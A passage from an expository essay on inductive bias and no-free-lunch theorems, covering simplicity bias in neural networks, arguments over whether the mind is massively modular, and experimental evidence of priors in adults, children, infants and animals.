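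They then gave tables of data to convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images. These networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. Goldblum and colleagues turned each column of a table into a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. The tables covered such subjects as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. The networks still performed well, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of this success:

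error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*).

Here *K* is roughly the compressed size of the network in bits, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − *δ*. For example, if a network compresses to 8,000 bits and trains on a million examples, we can be 99% confident that its error on new cases is at most 5.3 percentage points above its training error. The experiment suggests that these networks are biased toward simple rules in a way that is useful well beyond images.

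Language models gave similar results. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer arithmetic formulas. It could have learned this preference from its training text, so results from untrained models are more informative. Goldblum and colleagues set the parameters of GPT-2, an older model, at random and, without training it, had it generate sequences of ten symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Simpler sequences were exponentially more likely.

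Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that compute yes-or-no functions. When they chose the parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the function's complexity as measured by a standard compression method. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so without this bias almost every random network would compute a complex function. They found that the bias exactly counteracts this growth. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating one compression method as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity.

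Two papers address where such a bias comes from. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes how far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so a random choice of settings is likely to produce a simple function. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that the common practice of keeping parameters small already acts as a strong preference for functions with short programs.

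### A broad bias with exceptions

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the structure shared by real datasets "nullifies the limitations imposed by no free lunch theorems". They are right that one kind of network can handle many subjects, and that engineers don't need to design a new learner for each. But their untrained model had a strong preference between 0000000000 and 0110100010, which a learner with no bias would not have.

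Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, may not favour short programs in general. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random parameters almost never computes a function that is sensitive to at least one bit of every possible input, meaning a bit that would change the answer if flipped. One such function, FIRST, returns the first bit of the input. The paper predicts that transformers will be effectively unable to learn FIRST, though its proof covers only untrained networks. If the prediction is correct, transformers effectively cannot learn a function that takes only a very short program to write in any ordinary programming language.

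Another difficult case is parity, which is whether an odd number of certain bits are 1s. It also has a short program, but knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the answer, so a network can't learn the rule piece by piece. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research on learning such functions from noisy data, including a finding that transformers are so strongly biased toward simplicity that researchers can construct noisy datasets on which the transformers fail.

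Engineers can also change the preference. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews evidence that transformers have a stronger preference for simple functions than LSTMs, an older type of network. It also reports that the strength of the preference depends on the activation function, the rule each unit of a network uses to turn its input into an output. In 2025, researchers used specialized activation functions to build networks that favour complex functions instead.

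A preference for complexity can be useful. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution. A simple rule that seems to solve it probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. The paper proposes using a small network to detect such shortcuts so that a larger one can learn to avoid them. Yang and colleagues' language model made this kind of mistake when it copied an intermediate value instead of working out the answer.

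The evidence therefore suggests that the preference for simplicity is still a bias, though a broadly useful one. It works on photographs, flight delays and many other kinds of data because their patterns are simple by the network's standards. A learner with a different bias can do better when changing any relevant bit changes the correct answer, or when a shortcut is simpler than the correct rule.

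## Whether the argument carries over to evolved minds

Premise 5 is that people are learners in the sense the argument requires. In the theorems, a learner is a fixed mapping. For every possible record of observations and each question about an unseen case, it gives one answer or one set of probabilities over the answers.

A breakfast predictor is a mapping with seven entries, whereas a person's mapping would be a table too long for anyone to write down. Each line would pair one possible history of sights, sounds and other input, up to the moment of a question, with the answer the person would then give. Each person lives through only one of these histories, and Premise 5 depends on whether there is a fact about what the other lines contain.

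### A person as a mapping

Wolpert applies his theorems to scientists. A case is a way of setting up an experiment, the right answer is the outcome, and a learning situation is a set of physical laws, or a "universe". A scientist who always uses cross-validation to choose from the same list of methods is, he says, "simply a rule" that turns data into estimates. If one scientist predicts new experiments better than a colleague in some universes, the colleague must do better in the rest, at least when all universes have equal weight. This remains true if we consider only universes that agree on every experiment done so far.

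Sterkenburg and Grünwald are more cautious and allow that everyday reasoning, and even scientific reasoning, may be too informal for the theorems to cover. The theorems also don't cover methods that take inputs besides data, such as assumptions suited to the context.

The second exception, the model-dependent learner, is easier to deal with. It becomes a data-only learner once its user has supplied a model, but a person has no user. Some of a person's assumptions about a new problem arrive through the senses, as when a teacher explains that shape matters, and these are data. The rest come from the way the person's brain and body work, and these are part of the mapping. If the teacher is also doing some of the learning, the argument applies to the teacher and pupil together as one learner.

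Whether the proofs apply to informal reasoning depends on what "informal" means. If it means that nobody can state the rules, the proofs still apply, because they count right and wrong answers regardless of how the learner reached them. For every breakfast predictor, there is one three-day history in which it is wrong every morning, even if nobody knows how it reasons. The proofs also apply to reasoning that involves chance, because Wolpert's framework can represent a scientist by the probability that they propose each theory, given the data.

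The exception would be real if a person's entire history and physical state did not determine even the probability of each answer. There would then be no mapping, and premise 5 would fail. But this claim is much stronger than the claim that human judgment resists formal description. It implies that two people with identical bodies and pasts could differ in how likely they were to give a certain answer.

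People also change in ways that don't look like learning. Someone who is exhausted or has had a stroke may answer differently on the same evidence. We can include sleep, food and injuries in the history, so that the mapping covers the whole life of a particular body. I think this is legitimate, but it makes premise 5 less informative. The newborn and the statistician she becomes are now two stages of one learner, and it follows only that in some possible lives she would predict badly where another learner would have predicted well. This doesn't tell us how many such lives there are or whether anyone is likely to live one.

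People can also act on their predictions, for example by wedging the small blue sphere so that it stays put. The unknown facts are then what each action would bring about, and past observations don't settle those either. Some questions, such as what to name a child, may have no right answer, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for questions that do have right answers, provided that a person's history and physical state determine at least how likely each answer is.

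### Whether evolution could have started from nothing

Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's puzzle about how people infer so well in practice when the theorems hold and prior knowledge is so limited. An obvious answer is that evolution supplied the right biases, because creatures with bad ones died. This may also look like an objection to the argument, because if natural selection produced our biases from complete ignorance, then they came from data and nothing else was needed.

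Ebtekar and colleagues reply with a no-free-lunch result for learning to learn. Suppose there are ten tables of blocks, and each table has its own rule for which of the eight kinds of block are stable. A learner sees every block on the first seven tables. There are 256 ways to label the eight kinds as stable or unstable, so the other three tables could be labelled in 256³ ways, or about 16.8 million. Each possible labelling of the eighth table appears in exactly 256² of these, even if shape decided stability on all of the first seven.

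The proof treats each whole table as one case and its complete labelling as the answer. Learning to learn is then ordinary learning with bigger cases, so the earlier count applies. In general, if each problem is a function from *n* inputs to *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen *m* of *N* problems in full, there are *k*^((*N*−*m*)*n*) possible continuations. Any given function for the next problem appears in *k*^((*N*−*m*−1)*n*) of them, or one in *k*^*n*.

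They also describe a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a built-in function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day all the creatures face the same number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. There are no mutations, since the population already contains every variant.

If all the functions are equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives each day. After three days one in 6,859 is left, and every survivor deals correctly with 4, 8 and 11. If the fourth day brings a new number, say 0, the survivors divide evenly among the 19 possible outputs, and again only one in 19 lives. Three days of selection have left the population no better prepared for a new number than it was at the start.

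A small departure from the uniform mix changes this completely. The table shows what happens if one creature in a thousand starts with a particular function and the rest are a uniform mix. The cubic is the one from earlier, which matches *f*(*x*) = *x* at 4, 8 and 11 but gives 9 at 0.

| Starting population | Share of survivors that live through day four |
|---|---|
| Uniform mix | 5.3% |
| One in 1,000 has *f*(*x*) = *x* | 88% |
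| One in 1,000 has the cubic | 0.7% |

In the second and third rows, the favoured function makes up about 87% of the population after three days. Selection amplifies whichever starting bias fits the first three days, whether or not it also fits the fourth. Adding mutations wouldn't remove the need for a starting bias. If a mutation replaced a creature's outputs at random, the new outputs would be right one time in 19, and if mutations tended to produce some functions more than others, that tendency would be a bias.

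Ebtekar and colleagues do not think that life began with a uniform mix of functions. They suggest that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, perhaps even before there were cells, so functions that a simple circuit can compute would have been more common from the start. Selection could then favour the ones that worked. This history is speculative, but the conclusion that evolution did not get a bias from nothing doesn't depend on it. There is no special reason to treat a uniform population as the natural starting point. If the starting population was uniform, selection could not have produced useful expectations about new cases, and if it wasn't, the first bias came from physics and chemistry.

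Wolpert notes that learners with equal average performance can still differ head to head, which complicates the argument for creatures that compete with each other. He suggests that such differences might have had large effects on how life developed under natural selection, and they could help explain why some kinds of learner displaced others. But a creature that beats its rivals in the situations where they meet need not do well anywhere else, so this doesn't give evolution a way to produce a learner without limits.

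### From a bounded learner to a mind made of modules

Some psychologists draw a much stronger conclusion from the need for built-in expectations: that the mind must consist largely of special-purpose parts, or *modules*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed modules for perception and language in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but not for reasoning or deciding what to believe. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, later extended the idea to the whole mind. They compared it to a confederation of "hundreds or thousands" of dedicated computers, such as one for recognizing faces and another for detecting cheats.

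This view is known as *massive modularity*. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, identifies four features of a typical module in this sense: it deals with a restricted class of problems, it is innate, natural selection shaped it, and all normal humans have it. (Writers on this subject call a module "domain-specific", meaning that it handles one subject matter. That is a different use of "domain" from the set of situations that suit a learner's bias.)

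Cosmides and Tooby argue from optimality that different problems usually need different solutions. A mechanism that only has to find food can do so quickly and reliably, while one that also has to find mates and avoid predators must compromise. They write that "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none." Since selection favours better solutions, and our ancestors faced a great many problems, we should expect a great many specialized mechanisms.

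They also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive, and give three reasons.

The first is that what counts as an error depends on the problem. An animal looking for a mate makes an error if it chooses close kin, and one looking for food makes an error if it gets eaten. No single observable sign of failure covers both, so a general learner would not know what to avoid. A learner that discovered that sex leads to offspring, and then sought sex at every opportunity, would soon be worse off for that generalization.

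Next, some important facts are invisible within one lifetime. In W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, it pays to help a relative when

cost to the helper < *r* × benefit to the relative,

where *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the sibling has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. Costs and benefits here are changes in the chance of reproducing, and they show up only as statistics over many generations. Nobody who helps a brother can see whether they helped too much.

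The last reason is combinatorial explosion. A plan with 20 steps and two options at each step has about a million versions, and one with 40 steps has about a trillion. Cosmides and Tooby say that a system with nothing to guide it would have to evaluate every alternative it could define, and would not finish in time to escape a predator.

These are good arguments against a mind with no built-in expectations, but they don't show that the mind has modules, because a mind can have expectations without them. Tooby and Cosmides describe the system they argue against as one that can know only what is true "of every situation in any conceivable universe", which is close to Mitchell's unbiased learner.

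### The library model

Samuels makes this point with an alternative he calls the *library model*, in which a few general mechanisms do the reasoning, drawing on innate bodies of knowledge about particular subjects, such as objects, numbers or other people's minds. This knowledge consists of representations that are true or false and, like a library book, does nothing until it is used. The model allows modules for vision and language, but not for thinking in general.

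Samuels thinks Cosmides and Tooby conflate two meanings of "domain-general". It can mean that a mechanism isn't restricted to one subject, or that it also has no innate information about any subject. Their three reasons count only against mechanisms of the second kind. A reasoner of the first kind could inherit the information that close kin are bad mates, a rough version of Hamilton's rule, and hints about which options are worth considering.

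The argument from optimality has a similar gap. It shows at most that different problems need different *solutions*, and a body of knowledge can be a solution. Samuels also mentions the more common criticism that evolution does not always produce the best design and that we know little about which alternatives were available to our ancestors. His argument doesn't depend on this criticism.

The no-free-lunch literature does not support the claim about jacks of all trades either. Belot's better-but-no-best results show that for any learner, there is another that succeeds on everything the first does and on something more, so breadth does not always require giving up an ability. The broader learner may make extra mistakes before it settles down, though, and this slower learning can matter to an animal.

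The library model looks much like a model-dependent learner with inherited models. Its bias could be as strong as that of a thousand modules.

Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, gives an example of a general mechanism that needs even less inherited knowledge. Cosmides and Tooby had joked that a woman who chose a mate by the same taste preferences she used for food would choose a very strange one. Buller answers that they confuse a behaviour with the mechanism that produces it. A girl who learns by imitation might learn to pick plump, juicy peaches by copying her parents, and learn what to look for in a partner by copying how older women choose theirs. The same mechanism produces different behaviour in the two cases because its input is different.

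Buller thinks imitation is only part of the explanation. He proposes that the main human adaptation is the brain's plasticity, its ability to develop in response to its surroundings. A growing brain makes far more connections than it keeps, and the input it gets largely determines which survive. Specialized structures in an adult brain would then be products of a general process, much as particular antibodies are products of a general system for making them. On his account, people inherit only a small number of learning biases. For instance, infants attend to any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and skill with real faces develops gradually from there.

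### Why the evidence has not settled it

Experiments could in principle decide between modules and a library, but the two predict many of the same results. The best-known evidence for a cheat-detection module comes from a card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show R, J, 2 and 8. People have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an R on one side, it has a 2 on the other". The answer is R and 8, and Buller reports that on average only 4% of people get it. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, Coke, 22 and 16. In that version, 73% of people correctly choose beer and 16.

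Cosmides took the difference to show that rules about social exchange activate a special mechanism. Buller denies that there is good evidence for one. The result does suggest that people draw on something when they reason about drinking ages that they don't use for letters and numbers. But a general reasoner that knew about permissions and rule-breakers could show the same difference.

Samuels finds a similar stalemate over reasoning about other minds. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most four-year-olds pass. Samuels cites studies in which autistic adolescents and adults had considerable difficulty with such tests, even with IQs in the normal range, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, usually passed with average IQs in the 50s and 60s. Autism could be damaging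 either a module or a body of knowledge that Williams syndrome spares, and the results fit both explanations equally well. People with Williams syndrome also failed harder tests about other minds. Their module may have been partly impaired, or the harder tests may have required general reasoning. Samuels concluded that the data available in 1998 gave no reason to prefer either account.

Fodor objected to massive modularity for a different reason. Choosing the best explanation often depends on how well each candidate fits with everything else one believes, and on which of those beliefs are relevant. As *The Mind Almost Works That Way* presents his objection, simplicity and relevance are properties of whole sets of beliefs, and a collection of modules cannot deal with these properties. Someone wondering why the red blocks roll may need to remember a remark about spilled oil, which a module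 for blocks would not contain.

Steven Pinker, who had defended a modular view, replied in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor was modelling ordinary thought on the achievements of science over millennia, and that common sense may do nothing so impressive. Pinker also said that he had meant parts that are specialized as bodily organs are, not parts sealed off from the rest of the mind's information. Barrett and Kurzban defend modularity along the same lines in *Modularity in Cognition*, and complain that critics ignore its central idea, functional specialization. Dan Sperber, in *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001), even thinks Fodor's newer arguments favour massive modularity on balance, though he admits that we understand the mind's architecture so poorly that we can only "speculate intelligently".

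The later defences make the thesis easier to believe but less distinctive. If a module is any part with a specialized function, few critics would deny that the mind has many of them. Samuels's question about whether the specialized things are mechanisms or bodies of knowledge remains open. Woodward and Cowie point out in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* that nearly all the critics also accept that natural selection profoundly shaped the mind. In *Fodor on Cognition, Modularity, and Adaptationism*, Okasha (2003) rejects Fodor's doubts about whether human cognition is an adaptation, but agrees with him that massive modularity would not follow if it were.

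### A bias without modules

The no-free-lunch theorems concern only which answers a mind gives for which data, while modules are part of how it produces those answers. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, many different programs can compute the same mapping from data to answers. If one program had separate routines for red blocks and blue blocks, and another handled both with a single routine but gave identical answers, the two would have exactly the same inductive bias. A mind with a thousand modules, taken as a whole, is also a single mapping, so the theorems limit it as much as any other.

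Nearest-neighbour classification, a standard method, has a bias but no special-purpose parts. It stores every labelled case it is given and assigns a new case the label of the most similar stored one, using the same procedure for blocks, e-mails and emeralds. Its bias consists of its similarity measure and the assumption that similar cases have the same label. If shape counts three times as much as size or colour, for example, the method predicts that the small blue sphere will roll, like the small red one.

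Now suppose that changing any one feature of a block changes whether it is stable. If the method has seen seven of the eight kinds, the nearest ones to the eighth differ from it in one feature, so they all have the opposite label. The method therefore gets the eighth wrong, whichever kind it is. A learner that stored the same cases and measured similarity the same way, but gave the opposite of the nearest label, would get it right every time.

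## The expectations people bring to learning

Psychologists have to infer people's inductive biases from the answers they give when the data allow several. They can't inspect these biases directly, as they can the similarity measure that gives nearest-neighbour classification its bias.

Some experiments show only that people have a certain prior. Others show that people have it within the first months of life, and a few are evidence that it is innate rather than learned. The argument in five premises requires only that people have the prior, because a preference they picked up at school can mislead them as badly as one they inherited.

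In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths warns against treating a prior as a set of innate constraints. A person's prior combines everything that makes a hypothesis seem plausible to them, including what they know about other subjects and the limits of their memory. For example, people's guesses about how long a 60-year-old man will live fit the real distribution of lifespans, which shows a strong and accurate prior that they obviously learned.

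### A video game without the usual cues

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much adults depend on their expectations by removing the cues that trigger them. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to finish quickly but didn't tell them what the goal was. They redrew the game in several ways, keeping the layout and shortest route the same, and recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each version.

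| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as spikes as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
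| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

The last version was probably harder than the average of 20 minutes suggests. So many players gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. Making gravity pull sideways or reversing the arrow keys mattered less, and players took about 3 minutes with either change.

Knowing what a key is for also affected the order in which people explored. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Players were slower still in the misleading version, which suggests that they were following expectations that were now wrong, not just missing information.

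To test whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learns by trial and error. The program did about equally well without the cues to what objects are, where they are or what they can be used for. Like the players, however, it was slower when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, taking nearly twice as many moves. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar-looking patterns similarly and so builds in one of the players' expectations. The comparison is not exact, because the full game was too hard for the program.

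They also built a game to show how such expectations can hurt players. It contained a robot, a princess and several rewards in places that looked empty. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players' prior, though excellent for ordinary video games, hurt them in this one, as we would expect from premise 4.

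These experiments show that adults have priors and how much some of them matter, but not where they come from. Some must be learned, such as the expectation that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues point out that the cues whose removal did the most harm correspond to abilities that infants acquire first, such as picking out objects from a background. This is suggestive, but it compares only a handful of abilities, ranked by their importance in a single game.

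### Chains of learners

Masking requires the experimenter to guess which expectations people have. *Iterated learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007) used a method that needs no such guess. Each person in a chain learns from examples, and their answers become the examples for the next person. The answers should drift towards what the people in the chain all find most plausible, whatever the first person saw.

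We can see why by imagining learners who think that a relationship is either a rising line or a falling one, and give the rising line a prior of 80%. Suppose that each learner passes on a single clue, which points to the hypothesis they hold 75% of the time. The next learner applies Bayes's rule and then adopts each hypothesis with the probability it now has. A clue that points to "rising" raises its probability to 92%, and one that points to "falling" lowers it to 57%. If the first teacher holds that the line falls, the first learner adopts "rising" with probability

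0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.57 = 0.66.

The probability is 78% for the second learner and 80% for the third, and it stays at 80% after that. By then, the first teacher no longer affects the probability, which depends only on the prior.

The general proof is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis *h* has the probability that the prior gives it. The data *d* that this learner produces then have the probabilities that the next learner expects before seeing any. Averaging the next learner's updated beliefs over those data gives

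sum over *d* of P(*h* given *d*) × P(*d*) = P(*h*),

which is the prior again. Under fairly general conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else converges to it.

Kalish and colleagues tested 288 students in 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted the height of a vertical bar to match it by an unknown rule. Students saw the right answer after each of 50 training trials, then completed 50 test trials without it. Each student's test answers became the next student's training examples. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or a random pairing, with eight chains for each.

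By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising straight line, in which a wider bar goes with a taller one. The other four produced a falling line, and three of those had started with a falling line. Even the chains that started with random pairings produced straight lines within a few generations.

This is good evidence that the students shared a prior favouring rising lines, but it doesn't show how strong that preference was. The theorem assumes that learners share a prior and adopt hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. If people instead always choose the most probable hypothesis, a chain can exaggerate a weak preference. It is also unclear where the preference comes from. Students may have learned it, since by the time they reach university they have seen many graphs and paid many bills on which more of something costs more.

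### Errors that people share

Wrong answers can also reveal a prior if many people give the same ones. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13,606 attempts at 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

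In one puzzle, the rule was to turn any patch of one or two connected squares green. Several people recoloured all the blue and grey patches, whatever their size, and others recoloured only the blue ones. Both groups seem to have assumed that the rule depended on colour. Do and colleagues built neural networks with different assumptions about what counts as a unit (a square, a connected patch or everything of one colour), and found that networks with the wrong assumption could make the same mistakes as people. This makes it plausible that people's mistakes also came from a wrong assumption about units, but other processes could produce the same errors.

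Children have strong preferences among features too. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories, such as "modis", to 24 children aged five to seven. Each category depended on shape, size or surface pattern. Each child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds a pair. For one, three or all six pairs, the experimenter said which objects were modis, and the child then had to find the modis among 12 new objects. Children were about 22 percentage points more accurate on shape than on size, and identifying the modis in more pairs made no reliable difference.

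Qiu and Leong also trained a convolutional network on the same pictures. The contrast was sharpest when the objects in a pair differed in several ways at once, which made the relevant feature harder to isolate. These are the average scores with all six pairs named:

| Learner | Categories based on shape | Categories based on size |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 90% | 48% |
| Network | 60% | 100% |

Each score comes from only a few children, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the children did well on the categories that were hard for the network, and vice versa, so they did not simply differ in ability. The children resemble the shape-minded learner who saw the blue cube and the red sphere.

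A preference for shape at age five could have come from learning words. Linda Smith and colleagues tested this in 2002 by teaching 17-month-olds names for groups of invented objects that shared a shape. After several weeks, the toddlers also extended other new names by shape, and they learned object names at home faster than toddlers without the training. The groups of toddlers were small, but the result shows how experience with some categories can produce a bias that speeds up learning of others.

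### What infants expect

Researchers test infants to find priors that are less likely to come from schooling or language. Elizabeth Spelke and others developed the theory of core knowledge, according to which people build later learning on a few systems that appear early in life. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) draws on the theory to design a puzzle-solving program. It lists four of these systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and a possible fifth for social relations.

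Infants can't describe their expectations, so most of the evidence comes from where they look. In a well-known 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge, then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way through the space where the box should have been than when it stopped against the box, as if they expected the hidden box to still be there.

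Susan Rivera and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 1999. They reported that infants look longer at the full swing even when there is no box, perhaps because it contains more movement. This objection weakens the drawbridge experiment but not all the evidence, because other studies of hidden objects use different events. It also shows how hard it is to infer an expectation from a longer look.

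Even a reliable result in young infants may not hold at birth. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the infants lost interest, they looked longer at two separate pieces than at a whole rod, which suggests that they had taken the moving ends to be one object. In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues tried a similar test on newborns, who looked longer at the whole rod instead. The expectation therefore seemed to develop early but not to be innate. In 2006, however, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns did see a single rod if it moved in discrete jumps. Slater's newborns may have been unable to see the smooth movement well enough, which would leave open whether the expectation is innate.

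The evidence on number is more mixed. Karen Wynn reported in 1992 that when five-month-olds saw one doll go behind a screen and then another, they looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal one doll than two. Some laboratories could not reproduce this. In 2017 Joan Christodoulou and colleagues combined 26 samples with 550 infants and found a modest effect in the expected direction, which remained after they corrected for a probable bias toward publishing positive results. But the infants may have been tracking individual dolls, which would not require arithmetic.

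A claim about infants' social judgment has held up less well. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character trying to climb a hill, a second that pushed it up and a third that pushed it down. Of 28 infants aged six or ten months, 26 reached for the helper. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues later coordinated a replication in 37 laboratories, with usable data from 567 of the 1,018 infants tested. Of the infants who saw the social version, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The preference may not exist at this age, or it may be much weaker than the original result suggested. This is a good reason to assess the claims of core knowledge separately, since the new result does not count against expectations about solid objects.

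*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the core-knowledge priors as universal and says that children acquire them "typically before age four". These priors could still be learned from experience, since a four-year-old has spent thousands of hours handling objects.

Researchers can control an animal's experience much more strictly than an infant's. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reared newly hatched chicks alone, each with a small object that it came to treat as a companion. When the object disappeared, the chicks had to choose between two screens, only one of which was large enough to hide it. They consistently chose that screen, even if they had never been able to touch or peck at the object. This is better evidence of an innate expectation than any of the infant studies, though it comes from a species whose young can walk within hours of hatching.

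### Taste, noise and illness

Animals also provide the clearest demonstration that a learner finds some regularities easy to learn and others nearly impossible. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a tube that produced a flash and a click at every lick. Some rats later became ill from radiation or a toxin, and others got an electric shock. Garcia and Koelling then tested how the rats responded to the flavour and to the flashing, clicking tube separately.

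Rats that had been ill drank less of the flavoured water but were not put off by the flash and click. Rats that had felt shocks avoided the flash and click but kept drinking the flavoured water. The taste had always come with the flash and click, so the data fitted both hypotheses equally well for every rat. The rats chose between them according to the kind of harm that followed.

This pattern rules out the most obvious alternative explanations. If the flavour had been too faint to notice, the sick rats would not have learned about it either. If rats were poor at learning from flashes and clicks, the shocked rats would have ignored them. The rats must therefore be predisposed to link particular kinds of causes with particular kinds of effects.

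Adult rats might have learned from their many meals that food affects the stomach. Gayle Gemberling and Michael Domjan tested this possibility in 1982 with one-day-old rats. After illness, the rats avoided a taste but not the texture of a surface, while after shock they avoided the texture but not the taste. A rat seems unlikely to learn this difference in a day, so the bias is probably innate.

The bias suits an animal that finds food by smell and taste, but not every animal does. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail water that was both sour and blue, and then made them ill. Afterwards the rats avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, the blue more strongly. Quail find their food largely by sight, so colour is more useful to them as a warning. If animals could recognize a poisonous plant only by its colour, a rat would keep eating it after a quail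 had learned to stop.

### Cortex that takes on new work

Studies of the brain seem to be evidence against the idea that people bring particular expectations to learning. If the same piece of cortex can learn to see, hear or read, perhaps none are built into it.

Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex but arranged in a less orderly way. In an experiment the laboratory reported in 2000, ferrets with one rewired hemisphere learned to go one way for a light and another way for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets treated it as a light, although their vision there was less sharp than normal.

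People's brains can also reassign cortex without surgery. In people who have been blind since early in life, reading Braille activates areas that handle vision in sighted people. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that disrupting those areas with magnetic pulses caused reading errors. A few years later, doctors described a woman, blind from birth, who could still feel the dots but could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged these areas on both sides.

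Literacy is perhaps the most familiar example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection has had little time to adapt the brain to it. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults, including people who could not read and people who had learned as adults. The better someone could read, the more strongly a patch on the left side of their visual cortex responded to written words. Even people who had learned late showed this stronger response.

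These findings are a serious problem for the view that genes fix in detail what each region of cortex does. They are less of a problem for premise 4, because a region that learns from whatever input it gets may still learn in a particular way, as a convolutional network designed for photographs does when it is used on tables of flight delays. The ferrets' auditory cortex learned to detect edges, as visual cortex does with the same kind of input, so both regions may use similar learning procedures, which would still be a bias, though a broad one.

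This flexibility also appears to have limits. The patch of cortex that responds to print is in nearly the same place in all sighted readers, and Lior Reich and colleagues found in 2011 that Braille activates it in people who have been blind from birth. Something about that patch, perhaps its connections to language areas, seems to suit it to reading by either sight or touch. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer go further in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), arguing that famous cases of rewiring, including the ferrets, reveal abilities the cortex already had rather than truly new functions.

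Learning to read also means overcoming an older expectation that mirror images show the same object. The expectation makes sense for a cup, which is the same cup when it faces the other way, but "b" and "d" are mirror images and different letters. Children who are learning to write often reverse letters. Felipe Pegado and colleagues found that adults who can read are worse than adults who cannot at treating mirror images as the same. Practice can therefore change a visual bias, but the new bias is less useful for some tasks that suited the old one.

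### Language and the poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky's argument from the *poverty of the stimulus* is the best-known case for an innate prior in people. It holds that children learn rules of grammar that they could not work out from what they hear alone, so something innate must guide their learning.

The standard example is how English speakers form questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child could conclude that we move the first "is" to the front, or the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences, but they differ for "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", while moving the main one gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" The first rule looks simpler if a sentence is just a string of words. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions.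 The children made many mistakes, but never the one that moving the first "is" would produce.

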